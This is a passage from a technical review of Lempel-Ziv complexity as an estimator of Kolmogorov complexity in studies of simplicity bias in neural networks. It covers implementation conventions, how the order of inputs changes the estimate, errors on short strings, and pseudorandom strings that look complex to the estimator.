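| Copy of the first input | 64 zeros, then 64 ones | 3 | 21 |
| Copy of the last input | 01 repeated 64 times | 3 | 21 |
| Parity (1 if the number of ones is odd) | 01101001… | 13 | 91 |

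The parity function has a short program, which counts ones and checks whether the total is odd. Its string never becomes periodic, so LZ76 keeps starting new phrases and gives it a score around the middle of the scale. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that some non-random strings even reach the maximum LZ complexity.

The top of the scale lies well above 128 bits, although no 128-bit string needs a program much longer than itself. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the measure tends to stretch out high complexities, but argue that this is unlikely to affect their main results because they are not usually interested in the top of the range. *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map* (2024) handles the overshoot by rescaling:

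K̃(x) = log2(M) × (K_LZ(x) − min) / (max − min)

Here M is the largest possible number of different outputs of the map, and min and max are the lowest and highest K_LZ among the outputs the map can generate. For the set of all Boolean functions of seven inputs, log2 M is 128. With a maximum of 178.5, the rescaled complexity is 0 for the constant functions, about 8 for AND and about 63 for parity. Rescaling makes the values look like bits again, but it doesn't change the ranking of strings by complexity.

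### Why LZ76 and not LZ78

Dingle and colleagues write that there is "nothing fundamental" about their choice of estimator and report that their main results hold for other complexity measures. Mingard and colleagues prefer the 1976 method because it "is thought to work better" for short strings than other measures based on lossless compression. They cite earlier work for this claim and don't single out LZ78.

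The row of 128 zeros gives a more specific reason. Simplicity bias is a claim about simple outputs, and LZ78 performs worst on these at this length. It needs many phrases before its list contains anything long enough to be useful, whereas LZ76 can copy a stretch of any length as soon as one exists.

Erturk and colleagues, who include Dingle and Louis, measured a related weakness by flipping one random bit in 200-bit strings and recording how much the complexity estimate changed. When every string was equally likely, the average change was 3.0 bits for both LZ76 and LZ78. This average mostly reflects complex strings, because nearly all strings are complex. When they instead gave each level of complexity equal weight, using a sampling method that reaches the extremely rare simple strings, the average change rose to 7.8 bits for LZ76 and 36 bits for LZ78. One flip can add only a few bits to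 the true complexity (enough to specify the position of the flip), so a change of 36 bits is mostly error in the estimator.

This is probably because LZ78's list of phrases depends on where it cuts the string, so one changed bit can shift all the later cuts and fill the list with different phrases. LZ76 can copy from anywhere earlier in the string, so shifted cuts have less effect. The figure of 36 is approximate because the sampling had not fully converged for LZ78 on the simplest strings, but the gap between the methods is large. LZ76 also agreed more closely than LZ78 with context tree weighting, a predictor covered under code lengths from sequential prediction. This evidence supports choosing LZ76 over LZ78 for truth tables, though it doesn't show that LZ76 is close to K.

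### Differences between implementations

Two LZ76 programs can give different phrase counts for the same string. One reason is that some programs count an unfinished last phrase and others don't. The 16-bit example has six phrases if the unfinished one is counted and five if it isn't, so the estimate is 24 bits or 20. For 128-bit strings, leaving out unfinished phrases lowers K_LZ by 7 bits if both readings end in one, and by 3.5 bits if only one reading does.

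Some descriptions call the count the number of distinct phrases, which can give a slightly different result. For example, the string 00 splits into 0 and an unfinished 0, so it has two phrases but only one distinct phrase. Dingle and colleagues report a count of two for every constant string of two or more symbols, so they must count the leftover piece even when it repeats an earlier phrase.

Overlap has a larger effect. If a program only accepts copies that end before the current phrase begins, 128 zeros split into eight phrases instead of two, with lengths 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 1. This gives 56 bits if the program also lacks the special rule for constant strings. The 16-bit example only goes from six phrases to seven.

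Mixing conventions within a study would be a mistake, since the differences are as large as several steps of the scale and affect simple strings most. Across studies, a reported value such as 21 bits is hard to interpret without the code that produced it. Constant and alternating strings can help identify the convention. A program that returns 7 bits for 128 zeros either follows the formula of Dingle and colleagues or drops unfinished phrases. The alternating string 0101… of the same length can then be used to distinguish the two, since the formula gives it 21 bits and dropping the unfinished phrase gives it 14.

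### Normalised complexity

Longer strings have more phrases, so raw counts are not comparable between strings of different lengths. The normalised form divides the count by n / log2 n:

c / (n / log2 n) = c log2(n) / n

This is the estimated number of bits per symbol. For 128 bits, n / log2 n is about 18.3, so a string with 18 phrases gets a value just under 1. The 16-bit example gets 6 / 4 = 1.5, and the most complex random string that Mingard and colleagues saw gets about 1.39. Values above 1 occur because the strings are short. Erturk and colleagues note that the exact maximum of the unnormalised estimate is unknown but approaches n as strings get longer, so the highest normalised value falls towards 1.

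Functions with the same number of inputs have output strings of the same length, so normalisation divides their complexities by the same constant and doesn't affect how they compare. Normalisation helps compare functions of five inputs with functions of seven, but the comparison is imperfect because the excess above 1 is larger for shorter strings. It can also be used to estimate the entropy rate of a source from one long output.

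Authors also normalise in other ways. *Optimizing XML Compression* (2009) divides the LZ76 phrase count by the length alone, so a string of five symbols with four phrases has a complexity of 4/5 = 0.8. *Lempel-Ziv Complexity, Empirical Entropies, and Chain Rules* defines Lempel-Ziv complexity as the LZ78 quantity c log c and normalises it by dividing by n. The same normalised value can therefore mean quite different things in different papers.

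### The asymptotic theorem and a single string

The standard justification for the normalised count is a limit theorem. If a source of symbols is stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change over time, and ergodic in the sense explained earlier, then c log2(n) / n tends to its entropy rate h with probability 1 as n grows. The entropy rate is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next symbol given all the previous ones.

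Phrase lengths roughly explain why this is true. A typical block of L symbols from such a source has a probability of about 2^(−hL), so it appears about n × 2^(−hL) times in n symbols. That number drops below one when L is about log2(n) / h, so phrases tend to grow to roughly this length before they become new. The string then has about hn / log2 n phrases, and the normalised count is about h. For example, a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time has an entropy rate of 0.81 bits per toss, so a million tosses contain about 41,000 phrases of about 25 symbols each.

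LZ78 has a similar guarantee. According to *On Jacob Ziv's Individual-Sequence Approach to Information Theory*, it is universal for all stationary ergodic sources, meaning its compression ratio approaches the entropy rate without prior knowledge of the source. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite this kind of result to support their measure, writing that LZ complexity asymptotically equals Kolmogorov complexity for an ergodic source. Their claim holds for typical outputs, because the average Kolmogorov complexity per symbol also tends to the entropy rate.

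The theorem covers long, typical strings from a source, but a truth table is one given string of only 128 bits. Each random draw of a network's weights produces a whole truth table as a single message, not an endless stream of bits whose statistics stay the same. A truth table of 64 zeros followed by 64 ones looks like the output of one source in its first half and of another in its second. *Empirical entropy in context* raises the same doubt about ordinary text, pointing out that Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas analyse LZ78 for stationary ergodic sources in their textbook, although they say elsewhere in the book that English is probably not one.

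Even for an ideal source, the limit only describes what happens as n grows. *Optimizing XML Compression* notes that a single finite string often doesn't provide enough opportunity to learn the source. Convergence is also slow, especially for very regular strings, as discussed in the section on short strings. And the agreement with Kolmogorov complexity holds only with probability 1, since fair coin tosses could in principle produce the binary digits of π, which look random but come from a short program.

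Ziv and Lempel proved, without assuming any source, that in the limit LZ78 compresses every individual sequence at least as well as any finite-state compressor, a result summarised in *Empirical entropy in context*. A finite-state compressor has a fixed amount of memory, so it cannot, for instance, count without limit, and the result does not extend to programs in general.

The finite version of this result is too weak to be useful for 128-bit strings. According to *Lempel-Ziv Complexity, Empirical Entropies, and Chain Rules*, c log c is also the main term in a lower bound on the code length of any information-lossless encoder with s states, provided that log(s²) is negligible compared with log c. A 128-bit string has at most 36 LZ78 phrases, so log2 c is at most 5.2. The condition fails even for an encoder with six states, because log2(s²) is then also 5.2.

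## How the order of the inputs changes the estimate

Listing the inputs in a different order usually changes a Boolean function's truth-table string. XOR's string is 0110 when the inputs are in numerical order and 0011 when they are in the order 00, 11, 01, 10.

Valle Pérez and colleagues defend listing the inputs in numerical order. They argue that a low-complexity order has a negligible effect on Lempel-Ziv complexity, so the complexity of the string stays close to that of the function. Mingard and colleagues add that the order is built into the string, because bit i is always the output for the binary form of i. They accept that a much more complex order would change the Lempel-Ziv values and give a very different distribution of complexities, but they argue that it would misrepresent the function, since specifying it would take more bits. Neither group gives figures for a second order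 to support its argument.

### Reordering and Kolmogorov complexity

For Kolmogorov complexity the defence is correct. Let x be the string in numerical order and x_π the string in some other order π. A program that prints x, followed by instructions for rearranging its bits, prints x_π, and the reverse rearrangement recovers x. So

|K(x_π) − K(x)| ≤ K(π) + c

where c is a constant that depends on the reference computer. Any order that a short program can generate, such as counting upwards, counting downwards or sorting the inputs by their last bit, therefore changes K only a little.

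For an arbitrary order, the bound is no longer useful, because specifying one of the 128! ways to list 128 inputs takes log2(128!) ≈ 716 bits, more than five times the length of the string. (The figure comes from Stirling's formula, not from either paper.) A random reordering preserves only the number of ones, since it is equally likely to produce any arrangement of them. The function that copies its first input has 64 ones, and about 2^124 strings have 64 ones, so after a random reordering its string almost always has a complexity near 124 bits. The same is true of parity, which also has 64 ones. Both functions are as simple as before, and K(x_π | π), the complexity given the order, is still small.

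This covers K, but the studies compute K_LZ. No theorem limits the change in K_LZ to the length of the instructions for reordering.

### Seven functions that differ only in a name

Consider the seven functions of seven inputs that each copy one input to the output. They are the same function up to the numbering of the inputs, and saying which one is meant takes log2 7 ≈ 2.8 bits. Applying the LZ76 rule by hand, with the conventions of Dingle and colleagues, gives these phrases:

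| Input copied | String | Phrases | K_LZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 zeros, 64 ones | 0; 63 zeros and a 1; the rest | 21 |
| 2 | blocks of 32 | 0; 31 zeros and a 1; 31 ones and a 0; the rest | 28 |
| 3 | blocks of 16 | 0; 15 zeros and a 1; 15 ones and a 0; the rest | 28 |
| 4 | blocks of 8 | 0; 7 zeros and a 1; 7 ones and a 0; the rest | 28 |
| 5 | blocks of 4 | 0; 0001; 1110; the rest | 28 |
| 6 | blocks of 2 | 0; 01; 10; the rest | 28 |
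| 7 | 0101… | 0; 1; the rest | 21 |

Reading the strings backwards swaps zeros and ones and gives the same counts. The five middle inputs need an extra phrase because LZ76 must parse the switch from zeros to ones and the switch back before it can copy the remainder. The string for input 1 ends before it switches back. For input 7 the blocks have length one, so the switch back is a single 0, which has already occurred.

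A gap of 7 bits is modest, but the gap is larger for slightly less simple functions. Twenty-one functions output the XOR of two of the seven inputs, and log2 21 ≈ 4.4 bits are enough to pick one. The XOR of inputs 1 and 2 has the string of 32 zeros, 64 ones and 32 zeros, which splits into four phrases in both directions, so K_LZ is 28. The XOR of inputs 3 and 5 splits into seven phrases, of lengths 1, 4, 4, 8, 12, 8 and 91, and K_LZ is 49. Renaming two inputs therefore changes K_LZ by 21 bits, or six steps on the scale, so "negligible" is too strong a word when comparing the K_LZ of two particular functions.

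### Renaming and the plot of probability against complexity

The effect on the evidence for simplicity bias is much smaller, for a reason that neither group gives. In a fully connected network, every input feeds every neuron of the first layer, so swapping inputs 3 and 7 is equivalent to swapping their weights. If the weights are independent draws from one distribution, the swapped weights are exactly as probable as the original ones. All versions of a function that differ only in the order of the inputs therefore have the same probability P(f).

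Reordering the inputs of a perceptron, the simplest neural network, can change a function's K_LZ without changing its probability. A perceptron outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) plots probability against K_LZ for perceptrons with seven inputs and no adjustable threshold, separately for each number of ones in the output string. Among the functions with 64 ones, the points with especially high probability are 0101… and the strings equivalent to it after permuting the inputs. These are the seven functions that copy one input to the output. They all have the same probability, but two have a K_LZ of 21 and five have 28.

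If a researcher numbers the inputs differently before writing out the strings, each function gets the K_LZ that one of its renamed versions had before. Because that version has the same probability, the set of points in the plot and the distribution of complexities don't change. So, apart from sampling noise, none of the 7! = 5,040 ways of naming the inputs can create or hide a simplicity bias in such a network. The plot still has horizontal scatter, because functions that differ only in how the inputs are named have the same probability but can differ in K_LZ by 21 bits or more. This argument does not apply to convolutional networks or others that treat their inputs unequally.

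### Gray-code order

Other simple orders are not renamings, so the symmetry doesn't cover them. One is a Gray code, which lists the inputs so that each differs from the one before it in a single bit. For two-bit inputs, the standard version is 00, 01, 11, 10. A Gray code looks like an improvement on numerical order, which has large jumps. For seven-bit inputs, numerical order goes from 0111111 to 1000000 in the middle of the list, changing all seven bits.

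*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) has an example in which this jump matters. One function outputs 1 only for 1000000 and 0100000, which differ in two bits. Another outputs 1 only for 1000000 and 0111111, which differ in all seven bits, yet the two ones are next to each other in its output string. The paper gives the two functions similar complexities, and calculating K_LZ by hand gives 24.5 for the first and 28 for the second.

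The standard Gray code changes the scores as follows (again by hand, except for the numerical-order values that already appeared above).

| Function | K_LZ, numerical order | K_LZ, Gray-code order |
|---|---|---|
| Copy input 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Copy input 2 | 28 | 28 |
| Copy input 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 28 | 35 |
| Copy input 7 | 21 | 28 |
| AND of all inputs | 17.5 | 24.5 |
| Parity | 91 | 21 |

The Gray code makes the problem worse for the copying functions, whose scores now range from 21 to 35. Parity's score drops from the middle of the scale to nearly the bottom, because each step in the list flips one bit, so the number of ones alternates between even and odd and the string is 0101….

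It matters which of the two values for parity is right, because networks learn parity badly. Mingard and colleagues report that a network trained on part of the parity function can do worse than chance on the rest. If parity has a complexity of 91 bits, this is unsurprising, because the networks they study generalise poorly on complex targets. But at 21 bits, parity would be a clear exception to the rule that networks do well on simple targets. The defence based on K gives no reason to prefer either order, because a short program generates each of them and so parity has low K in both.

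No order can keep all neighbours together. Each input has seven neighbours that differ from it in one bit, but at most two of them can be next to it in a string. Of the 448 neighbouring pairs, the Gray code places 127 next to each other, and numerical order places 64. One could instead write the outputs as a table with 8 rows and 16 columns, put the rows and columns in Gray-code order, and search for repeated rectangles. An output away from the table's edges is then next to four of its seven neighbours, but one still has to choose which three input bits number the rows.

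### Averaging or minimising over orders

Another remedy is to keep numerical order but compute the complexity for every way of renaming and negating the inputs, then take the mean or the minimum. This removes the dependence on names. The 7 inputs can be renamed in 7! ways and negated in 2^7 ways, which gives 5,040 × 128 = 645,120 orders. Every copying function then has a mean of 26 bits, (2 × 21 + 5 × 28) / 7, and a minimum of 21.

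K_LZ already contains a very small version of this remedy, since its forward and backward readings are two of the 645,120 orders.

The minimum corresponds to a description that states which order to use and then gives the string in that order. Stating the order takes log2 645,120 ≈ 19.3 bits, 12.3 for the names and 7 for the negations. This number is the same for every function, so leaving it out doesn't affect a ranking. But searching over so many orders also gives irregular functions more chances to get a low estimate by chance. If the estimator is the length of an actual code, the counting argument limits this effect. In any one order, fewer than one string in 2^30 has a code shorter than 98 bits, so across all the orders, fewer than one function in about 1,600 gets below 98 bits. K_LZ is not a code length, so one would have to measure the effect on random strings.

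The case for averaging over negations of the inputs is less clear than the case for averaging over renamings. A function that outputs 1 for a single input has a K_LZ of 17.5 if that input is 0000000 or 1111111, 21 if it is 0111111 or 1000000, and 24.5 for each of the other 124. Treating these 128 functions as equally simple is reasonable, because a description that negates an input is barely longer than one that doesn't. But when a network's inputs are coded as 0 and 1, negating an input can change a function's probability. The perceptron without a threshold always outputs 0 for 0000000, so it can copy input 1 but can never output its negation. Averaging over negations gives both functions the same complexity, so the difference in their probabilities needs another explanation.

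Computing the exact mean over these orders takes more than half a million parses per function, which is feasible for a few hundred functions but slow for the many millions that random sampling can produce. A random sample of orders would approximate the mean well. No study of simplicity bias appears to have used either method, or to have published K_LZ values for truth tables in a second order.

### Measures that need no order

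Some measures work on the function directly, and Valle Pérez and colleagues used three of them alongside K_LZ. The first is the size of a Boolean expression. They ran the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, which rewrites a truth table as a small OR of ANDs, and counted the operations in the result. The second is the generalisation complexity of Franco and co-workers. It takes the average fraction of an input's neighbours that have a different output, once for neighbours one bit away and once for neighbours two bits away, and adds the two averages. The third is the critical sample ratio.

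Renaming the inputs leaves all three unchanged. For every copying function, one of the seven one-bit flips and six of the 21 two-bit flips change the output, so the generalisation complexity is 1/7 + 2/7 ≈ 0.43. *A measure for the complexity of Boolean functions* gives a smaller example using only the first term, for one-bit flips, where the AND of two inputs has a complexity of 0.5 and their XOR has 1.

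Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the probability of a function falls as each of the three measures rises, much as it does with K_LZ. Because none of these measures depends on the order of the inputs, this is the best available evidence that their network's simplicity bias is not an artefact of numerical order.

Expression size, generalisation complexity and the critical sample ratio are poor substitutes for K. Parity has a short program, but its shortest OR of ANDs has 64 terms with seven inputs each, because no two of its terms can merge. This is the largest number of terms any function needs. Its generalisation complexity is 1 + 0 = 1, since every one-bit flip changes the output and no two-bit flip does. A function made of coin tosses also scores about 1 (0.5 + 0.5). The critical sample ratio is at its maximum for both parity and the copying functions. Mingard, Seier and colleagues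 (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, make a stronger case for expression size. For the networks they study, the length of the shortest OR of ANDs corresponds to the smallest weights that can compute the function. That makes it a good measure of what is simple for those networks, which is different from having a short program.

### Grids, images and text

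For real-valued networks on a grid, the order is a path through a square. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) describes several alternatives to going row by row. A snake path reverses direction on every other row, a Hilbert curve repeatedly divides the square into quadrants and joins them in one continuous line, and a Z-order curve interleaves the binary digits of the row and column numbers. Each point on a 64 × 64 grid has a 12-bit address, with six bits for the row and six for the column. Row-by-row order and Z-order both count through these addresses numerically but arrange the bits differently, so switching between them amounts to renaming the input bits.

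The only published check of order in this literature seems to be in an appendix by Teney and colleagues. They rounded the outputs of networks on 64 × 64 grids to ten levels, applied Lempel-Ziv compression along snake, zig-zag and spiral paths, and found "very little difference", though they give no figures. They then chose to read the grid column by column. Their result suggests that order matters little for smooth functions of two inputs. It is weaker evidence for truth tables, because all three paths move between nearby points, while numerical order on a seven-dimensional cube makes long jumps.

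A path that ignores the distance between inputs hides structure from the compressor. *Using Space-Filling Curves and Fractals to Reveal Spatial and Temporal Patterns* (2025) took synthetic images with known correlations between pixels and read them in random order, row by row, and along a Hilbert curve. The random-order series no longer reflected the correlations, and the Hilbert curve was the most reliable of the three. The test measured fluctuations in the series, not compressed length, but a compressor loses the same information. For this reason, *Entropy estimation in bidimensional sequences* (2022) scans along a Hilbert curve before compressing. According to *Scanning and Sequential Decision Making for Multi-Dimensional Data*, the Peano-Hilbert scan is asymptotically optimal for compressing individual images. Like the limit theorems for Lempel-Ziv, this theorem offers no guarantee for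 a grid of a few thousand points.

When a network has too many inputs for a grid, Teney and colleagues ordered the outputs along the path they used to sample the inputs. For images of digits with an added colour, they picked random corners of the input cube, walked in a straight line from each corner to the next, and recorded the output at evenly spaced points. They compressed the differences between successive outputs, so that 10, 12, 15, 18 became 2, 3, 3, because this made the estimates more stable. The order along each line is natural, but the estimate depends on which corners were picked.

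A collection of photographs has no such path, and a careless order can reveal the labels. If a file lists 500 cats and then 500 dogs, the correct labels are 500 zeros followed by 500 ones. Lempel-Ziv splits this string into three phrases, giving a K_LZ of about 30 bits, while the same labels in shuffled order look random. The critical sample ratio and coding the labels given the images both avoid this problem.

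Text that a language model generates already has an order, so the problem of choosing one arises only when the string consists of the model's answers to separate questions.

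## Errors on short strings and on strings that only look random

K_LZ can also be inaccurate for two reasons unrelated to input order. A short string gives the phrase counter too little data, so the count reflects the string's length as well as its regularity. This error shrinks as strings get longer. A string can also come from a short program without containing any of the repeats that the counter detects, and the resulting error can grow without limit.

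### How slowly the phrase count converges

Lempel and Ziv proved in 1976 that the number of phrases c in a binary string of N bits satisfies

c < N / ((1 − ε) log2 N), where ε = 2 (1 + log2 log2 2N) / log2 N

If ε were zero, K_LZ could never exceed the length of the string. At N = 128, however, ε is 8/7, which makes the right-hand side negative and the bound meaningless. *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size* (Estevez-Rams, Lora Serrano and colleagues, 2013) notes that the bound applies only when ε is below 1. For binary strings, ε drops below 1 at about 360 bits, and for strings over a 27-symbol alphabet at more than 10,000 symbols. For binary strings it then falls very slowly, to 0.54 at a million bits and 0.1 at 4 × 10^50 bits.

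In their simulations, strings of coin tosses mostly had more than N / log2 N phrases, which means their K_LZ was higher than their length. The excess was 1.7% at 100,000 tosses. At 128 bits it can reach 40%, as it does for the random string that scored 179.

The size and sign of the error also depend on the source. Estevez-Rams and colleagues generated 50 strings of 100,000 symbols from each of several sources with known entropy rates and compared the average normalised count with the true rate. Some strings came from biased coins and others from the logistic map, a one-line equation that produces chaotic sequences, which they turned into bits by recording the sign of each value.

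| Source | True entropy rate | Normalised count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 1.017 | +1.7% |
| Coin with 1/4 ones | 0.811 | 0.814 | +0.4% |
| Coin with 1/16 ones | 0.337 | 0.323 | −4.1% |
| Coin with 1/64 ones | 0.116 | 0.106 | −8.5% |
| Logistic map, r = 1.8 | 0.583 | 0.641 | +9.9% |
| Logistic map, r = 1.7499 | 0.260 | 0.292 | +12.5% |

Because the errors have different signs, the count could rank two sources in the wrong order when their entropy rates differ by 15%, even with 100,000 symbols from each.

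The estimate has random scatter in addition to this bias. *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* gives a formula by Amigó and Kennel for the standard deviation of the estimate, which assumes that phrase lengths are independent draws from a normal distribution. The standard deviation of the phrase count c is σ c^(3/2) / N, where σ is the standard deviation of the phrase lengths. For a 128-bit string with 22 phrases and σ = 2, which is typical of a random-looking string, this is 1.6 phrases, or 11 bits of K_LZ. Averaging the forward and backward counts reduces the scatter somewhat, but a difference of 7 bits between two irregular truth tables is still very weak evidence of which is more complex.

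The same article tested the estimate on three simple sources at lengths from 256 to 500,000 symbols. As the researchers varied each source's parameter, the estimate followed the general trend of the true entropy rate even at 256 symbols. However, the plots rescale every curve to run from 0 to 1, which hides any constant offset. The result is therefore good evidence that the count can rank 256-symbol strings from one family, but it gives little evidence about whether the values themselves are right.

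A large alphabet makes the error much larger. In another test in the article, half a million independent draws from 28,256 equally likely symbols gave an estimate of only 55% to 80% of the true entropy. Most symbols had appeared fewer than 20 times, so the string was too short for an alphabet of that size. Text from a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has the same problem if each token counts as one symbol.

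### Correcting for length

One remedy is to compute the normalised count for longer and longer pieces of the string, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate to infinite length. Schürmann and Grassberger proposed that the count is approximately h + b log2(N) / N^γ, where N is the length of the piece, h is the true entropy rate, and b and γ are constants fitted to the data. Estevez-Rams and colleagues report that Lesne, Blanc and Pezard tested this in 2009 on sequences of around 1,000 symbols and judged the results a good compromise. When Estevez-Rams and colleagues tested it at 100,000 symbols, the fit barely helped, reducing the error for the logistic map at r = 1.8 from 9.9% to 8.9%.

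Extrapolation makes no sense for a truth table because the first 64 bits of a 128-bit table, which are the outputs for inputs that begin with 0, describe a different function rather than a shorter sample of the same one.

Another remedy is to divide the count by that of a random string of the same length. Estevez-Rams and colleagues object that random strings do not have the highest possible count, so the ratio can exceed 1, and they cite a 2006 study of biomedical signals by Hu, Gao and Principe as an example. They prefer to divide by the largest count they can construct for that length, which keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. But at 100,000 symbols, their method gives 0.88 for a fair coin, an error of 12%. Neither method, nor the usual normalisation, changes the ranking of truth tables of equal length.

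Comparing a string with shuffled copies of itself changes the ranking. The researcher shuffles the string's symbols many times, computes K_LZ for each copy, and divides the original score by the copies' average score. The copies have the same length and the same number of ones as the original, so a ratio well below 1 shows that the order of the symbols contains regularities.

This correction works only if the length bias is the same for the copies as for the original. *Revisiting entropy* makes this assumption explicitly when it uses shuffled series to correct a related quantity, the flow of information between two signals. The table above gives reason to doubt the assumption, because the bias differs between structured sources and coins, and a shuffled string is like a series of coin tosses.

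Shuffling has a more serious drawback for truth tables, because removing the effect of the number of ones also removes a real source of simplicity. The string for the AND of seven inputs, 127 zeros and a 1, has a K_LZ of 17.5. Its shuffled copies, which have a single 1 in a random position, average 24.3, so the ratio is 0.72. The function that copies its first input scores 21 and its shuffled copies score around 150, a ratio of about 0.14. By this measure, AND is about five times as complex as copying an input. Shuffling a constant function doesn't change it, so its ratio is 1, the value expected of a random string. Comparing a string with its shuffled copies is therefore useful for detecting structure in the order of the outputs, but it measures simplicity poorly.

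Researchers can also shuffle whole blocks, which keeps the patterns inside each block and destroys those that span several. A 128-bit truth table in numerical order consists of 16 eight-bit blocks, each listing the outputs for one setting of the first four inputs. For parity, eight of these blocks are 01101001 and the other eight are 10010110. They can be arranged in only 12,870 ways, so about 14 bits are enough to identify each arrangement. The block-shuffled copies are therefore nearly as simple as parity itself, while a copy with all its bits shuffled is almost certainly complex.

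### A hundred million random truth tables

Mingard and colleagues drew 10^8 truth tables of 128 bits uniformly at random and compared the distribution of their K_LZ scores with that of an ideal compressor. An ideal compressor gives the maximum complexity to half of all strings, one bit less to a quarter, two bits less to an eighth, and so on. Nearly all of 10^8 random strings would therefore score within about 27 bits of the maximum, and none would score above about 128.

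K_LZ stretches out the top of the scale. Going from two strings to 2^128 strings takes 127 doublings. An ideal compressor uses one bit for each doubling, while K_LZ spreads them over the 172 bits between 7 and 179. Near the top, a higher score mostly reflects scatter, because nearly all strings have a true complexity close to 128 bits.

K_LZ also differs from an ideal compressor at the simple end of the scale. An ideal compressor would give about 65,000 strings a complexity of 17 bits, but only four strings have a K_LZ of 17.5, and only two score lower. The counting argument allows a better code to describe all six in far fewer bits.

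A sample of 10^8 strings can't show how K_LZ is distributed between these two ends, because simple strings are too rare. Mingard and colleagues fill the gap with a straight line on a logarithmic plot, from the edge of the sampled region to the one point they know exactly, a probability of 2 × 2^−128 at K_LZ = 7. They support this kind of extrapolation with functions of five inputs, of which there are only about 4.3 billion, so sampling reaches the simplest ones. For a network with unusually large weights, the probability of each complexity level grew exponentially with complexity, as the straight line assumes.

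They also note that the problems of finite length are worse for strings of 32 and 16 bits, which represent functions of five and four inputs. At 16 bits, K_LZ increases in steps of 2 and takes about a dozen values across all 65,536 functions. These problems are smaller with seven inputs, but researchers can check every function of four or five inputs.

### The highest scores do not go to random strings

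It would be natural to expect random strings to have the most phrases. Estevez-Rams and colleagues show that they don't, by giving a procedure that builds strings with more:

1. Write 0 and then 1.
2. Go through the two-bit strings in the order 00, 01, 10, 11. Append each one only if it would form a complete new LZ76 phrase.
3. Do the same for the three-bit strings, then the four-bit strings, and so on.

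In step 2, 00 qualifies. The string is then 0100, which already contains 01 and 10, so the procedure skips both and appends 11. Among the three-bit strings, only 000 and 101 qualify. After 39 bits the result is

0, 1, 00, 11, 000, 101, 0000, 0111, 1011, 00100, 01011, 01110

The phrases are about as short as possible, so the string contains nearly as many as it can. Its 12 phrases, at log2 39 ≈ 5.3 bits each, give a score of 63 bits for a string of length 39. The string has 11 phrases when read backwards, and averaging the two directions gives a K_LZ of about 61 bits.

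A program for this string needs only the three steps and the length N at which to stop. Writing N takes about log2 N bits, so the program hardly grows with N, while the score grows almost in proportion to it. In the simulations, coin tosses had fewer phrases on average than the constructed strings at nearly every length up to a million, and at 100,000 they had 88% as many. The constructed strings also fail simple tests of randomness. Each of the 64 six-bit patterns has a share of about 1.56% in a million coin tosses, but the shares range from 1.41% to 1.68% in a constructed string.

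For long strings, K_LZ ranks the output of a short loop above coin tosses. The loop's procedure exploits the phrase-counting rule itself, so the error goes beyond missing a regularity. There is no reason to expect a network to follow such a procedure, so the result is mainly a warning about the highest K_LZ values.

### Pseudorandom generators and the digits of π

A more realistic problem is a string that looks random even though nobody designed it to fool a phrase counter. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a small number, the seed, into a long irregular sequence. One simple generator starts with a 32-bit seed and repeatedly multiplies the current number by 1,664,525, adds 1,013,904,223 and keeps the last 32 bits. From a seed of 0, the next four numbers are 1,013,904,223, then 1,196,435,762, then 3,519,870,697, then 2,868,466,484. Written in binary, they form a 128-bit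 string.

Parsing this string by hand gives 23 phrases forwards and 22 backwards, so K_LZ is 157.5, almost 30 bits more than the length of the string. Yet the generator can produce at most 2^32 different strings, one for each seed. Therefore

K(x) ≤ 32 + (length of the generator's program) + c

for every string x that it produces. The two constants in the rule take 21 and 30 bits to write down, which leaves 45 bits for the instructions before the bound reaches 128. On many reference computers the instructions would take more than that, so at this length the bound may prove nothing unless the computer has the generator built in. This is the problem of the additive constant again. For longer strings it disappears, because a million bits from the same generator need the same program and the same seed, and a phrase counter still sees a largely irregular string.

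The digits of π behave similarly. The first 128 binary digits after the point split into 21 phrases forwards and 22 backwards, which gives a K_LZ of 150.5. Estevez-Rams and colleagues compared much longer expansions of π, √2 and the golden ratio with coin tosses and could not tell them apart by phrase count. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) explains that this happens because Lempel-Ziv coding responds only to the statistics of blocks much shorter than the whole string, and as far as anyone can tell, every short block is as common in π as in a random sequence.

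Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2015), in *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results*, say that compression can show that a string is not random but cannot show that it is random. This is the asymmetry between low and high estimates noted earlier.

The generator's outputs make up at most one in 2^96 of the 128-bit strings, so a truth table drawn uniformly at random will never be one of them in practice. But a network's functions are not drawn uniformly, and the aim of these studies is to find out which rare functions networks favour. If networks favoured pseudorandom functions, K_LZ would make a bias towards short programs look like a bias towards complexity.

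### The condition that a map is "well behaved"

Dingle and colleagues list conditions under which a map from inputs to outputs should show simplicity bias, and Valle Pérez and colleagues apply them to the map from a network's weights to its function. One condition is that the map is well behaved, meaning that it doesn't mainly produce pseudorandom outputs such as the digits of π. Without this condition, the predicted relation between probability and estimated complexity could fail, because the estimator would label these simple outputs as complex.

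Valle Pérez and colleagues give reasons to think that networks satisfy this condition. They expect that a neural network will not predict the outputs of a good pseudorandom generator. They also found no function with both a high probability and a high K_LZ, as a pseudorandom function that the network favoured would have. Still, they call this "perhaps the least understood condition within simplicity bias" and say that knowing when to trust complexity estimators is a deep problem that needs further research.

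The expectation about generators is plausible, but a network that cannot imitate a particular generator could still compute some other function that has a short program and looks random. Parity is a mild example, since it has a short program and a K_LZ of 91.

The missing high-probability functions are stronger evidence, but they rule out only a strong preference for a few pseudorandom functions, not a preference spread thinly over a great many. Consider a map that picks a random 32-bit seed and prints the generator's output. A sample of 10^8 draws would contain about a million pairs of identical strings, while the same number of uniform draws from all 2^128 strings would almost certainly contain none. The repeats would show that the strings were simple even though each had a high K_LZ. With a 64-bit seed, however, 10^8 draws would almost certainly contain no repeats. The sample would then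 look just like one of truly complex functions, although each function would have a program only as long as the generator plus 64 bits.

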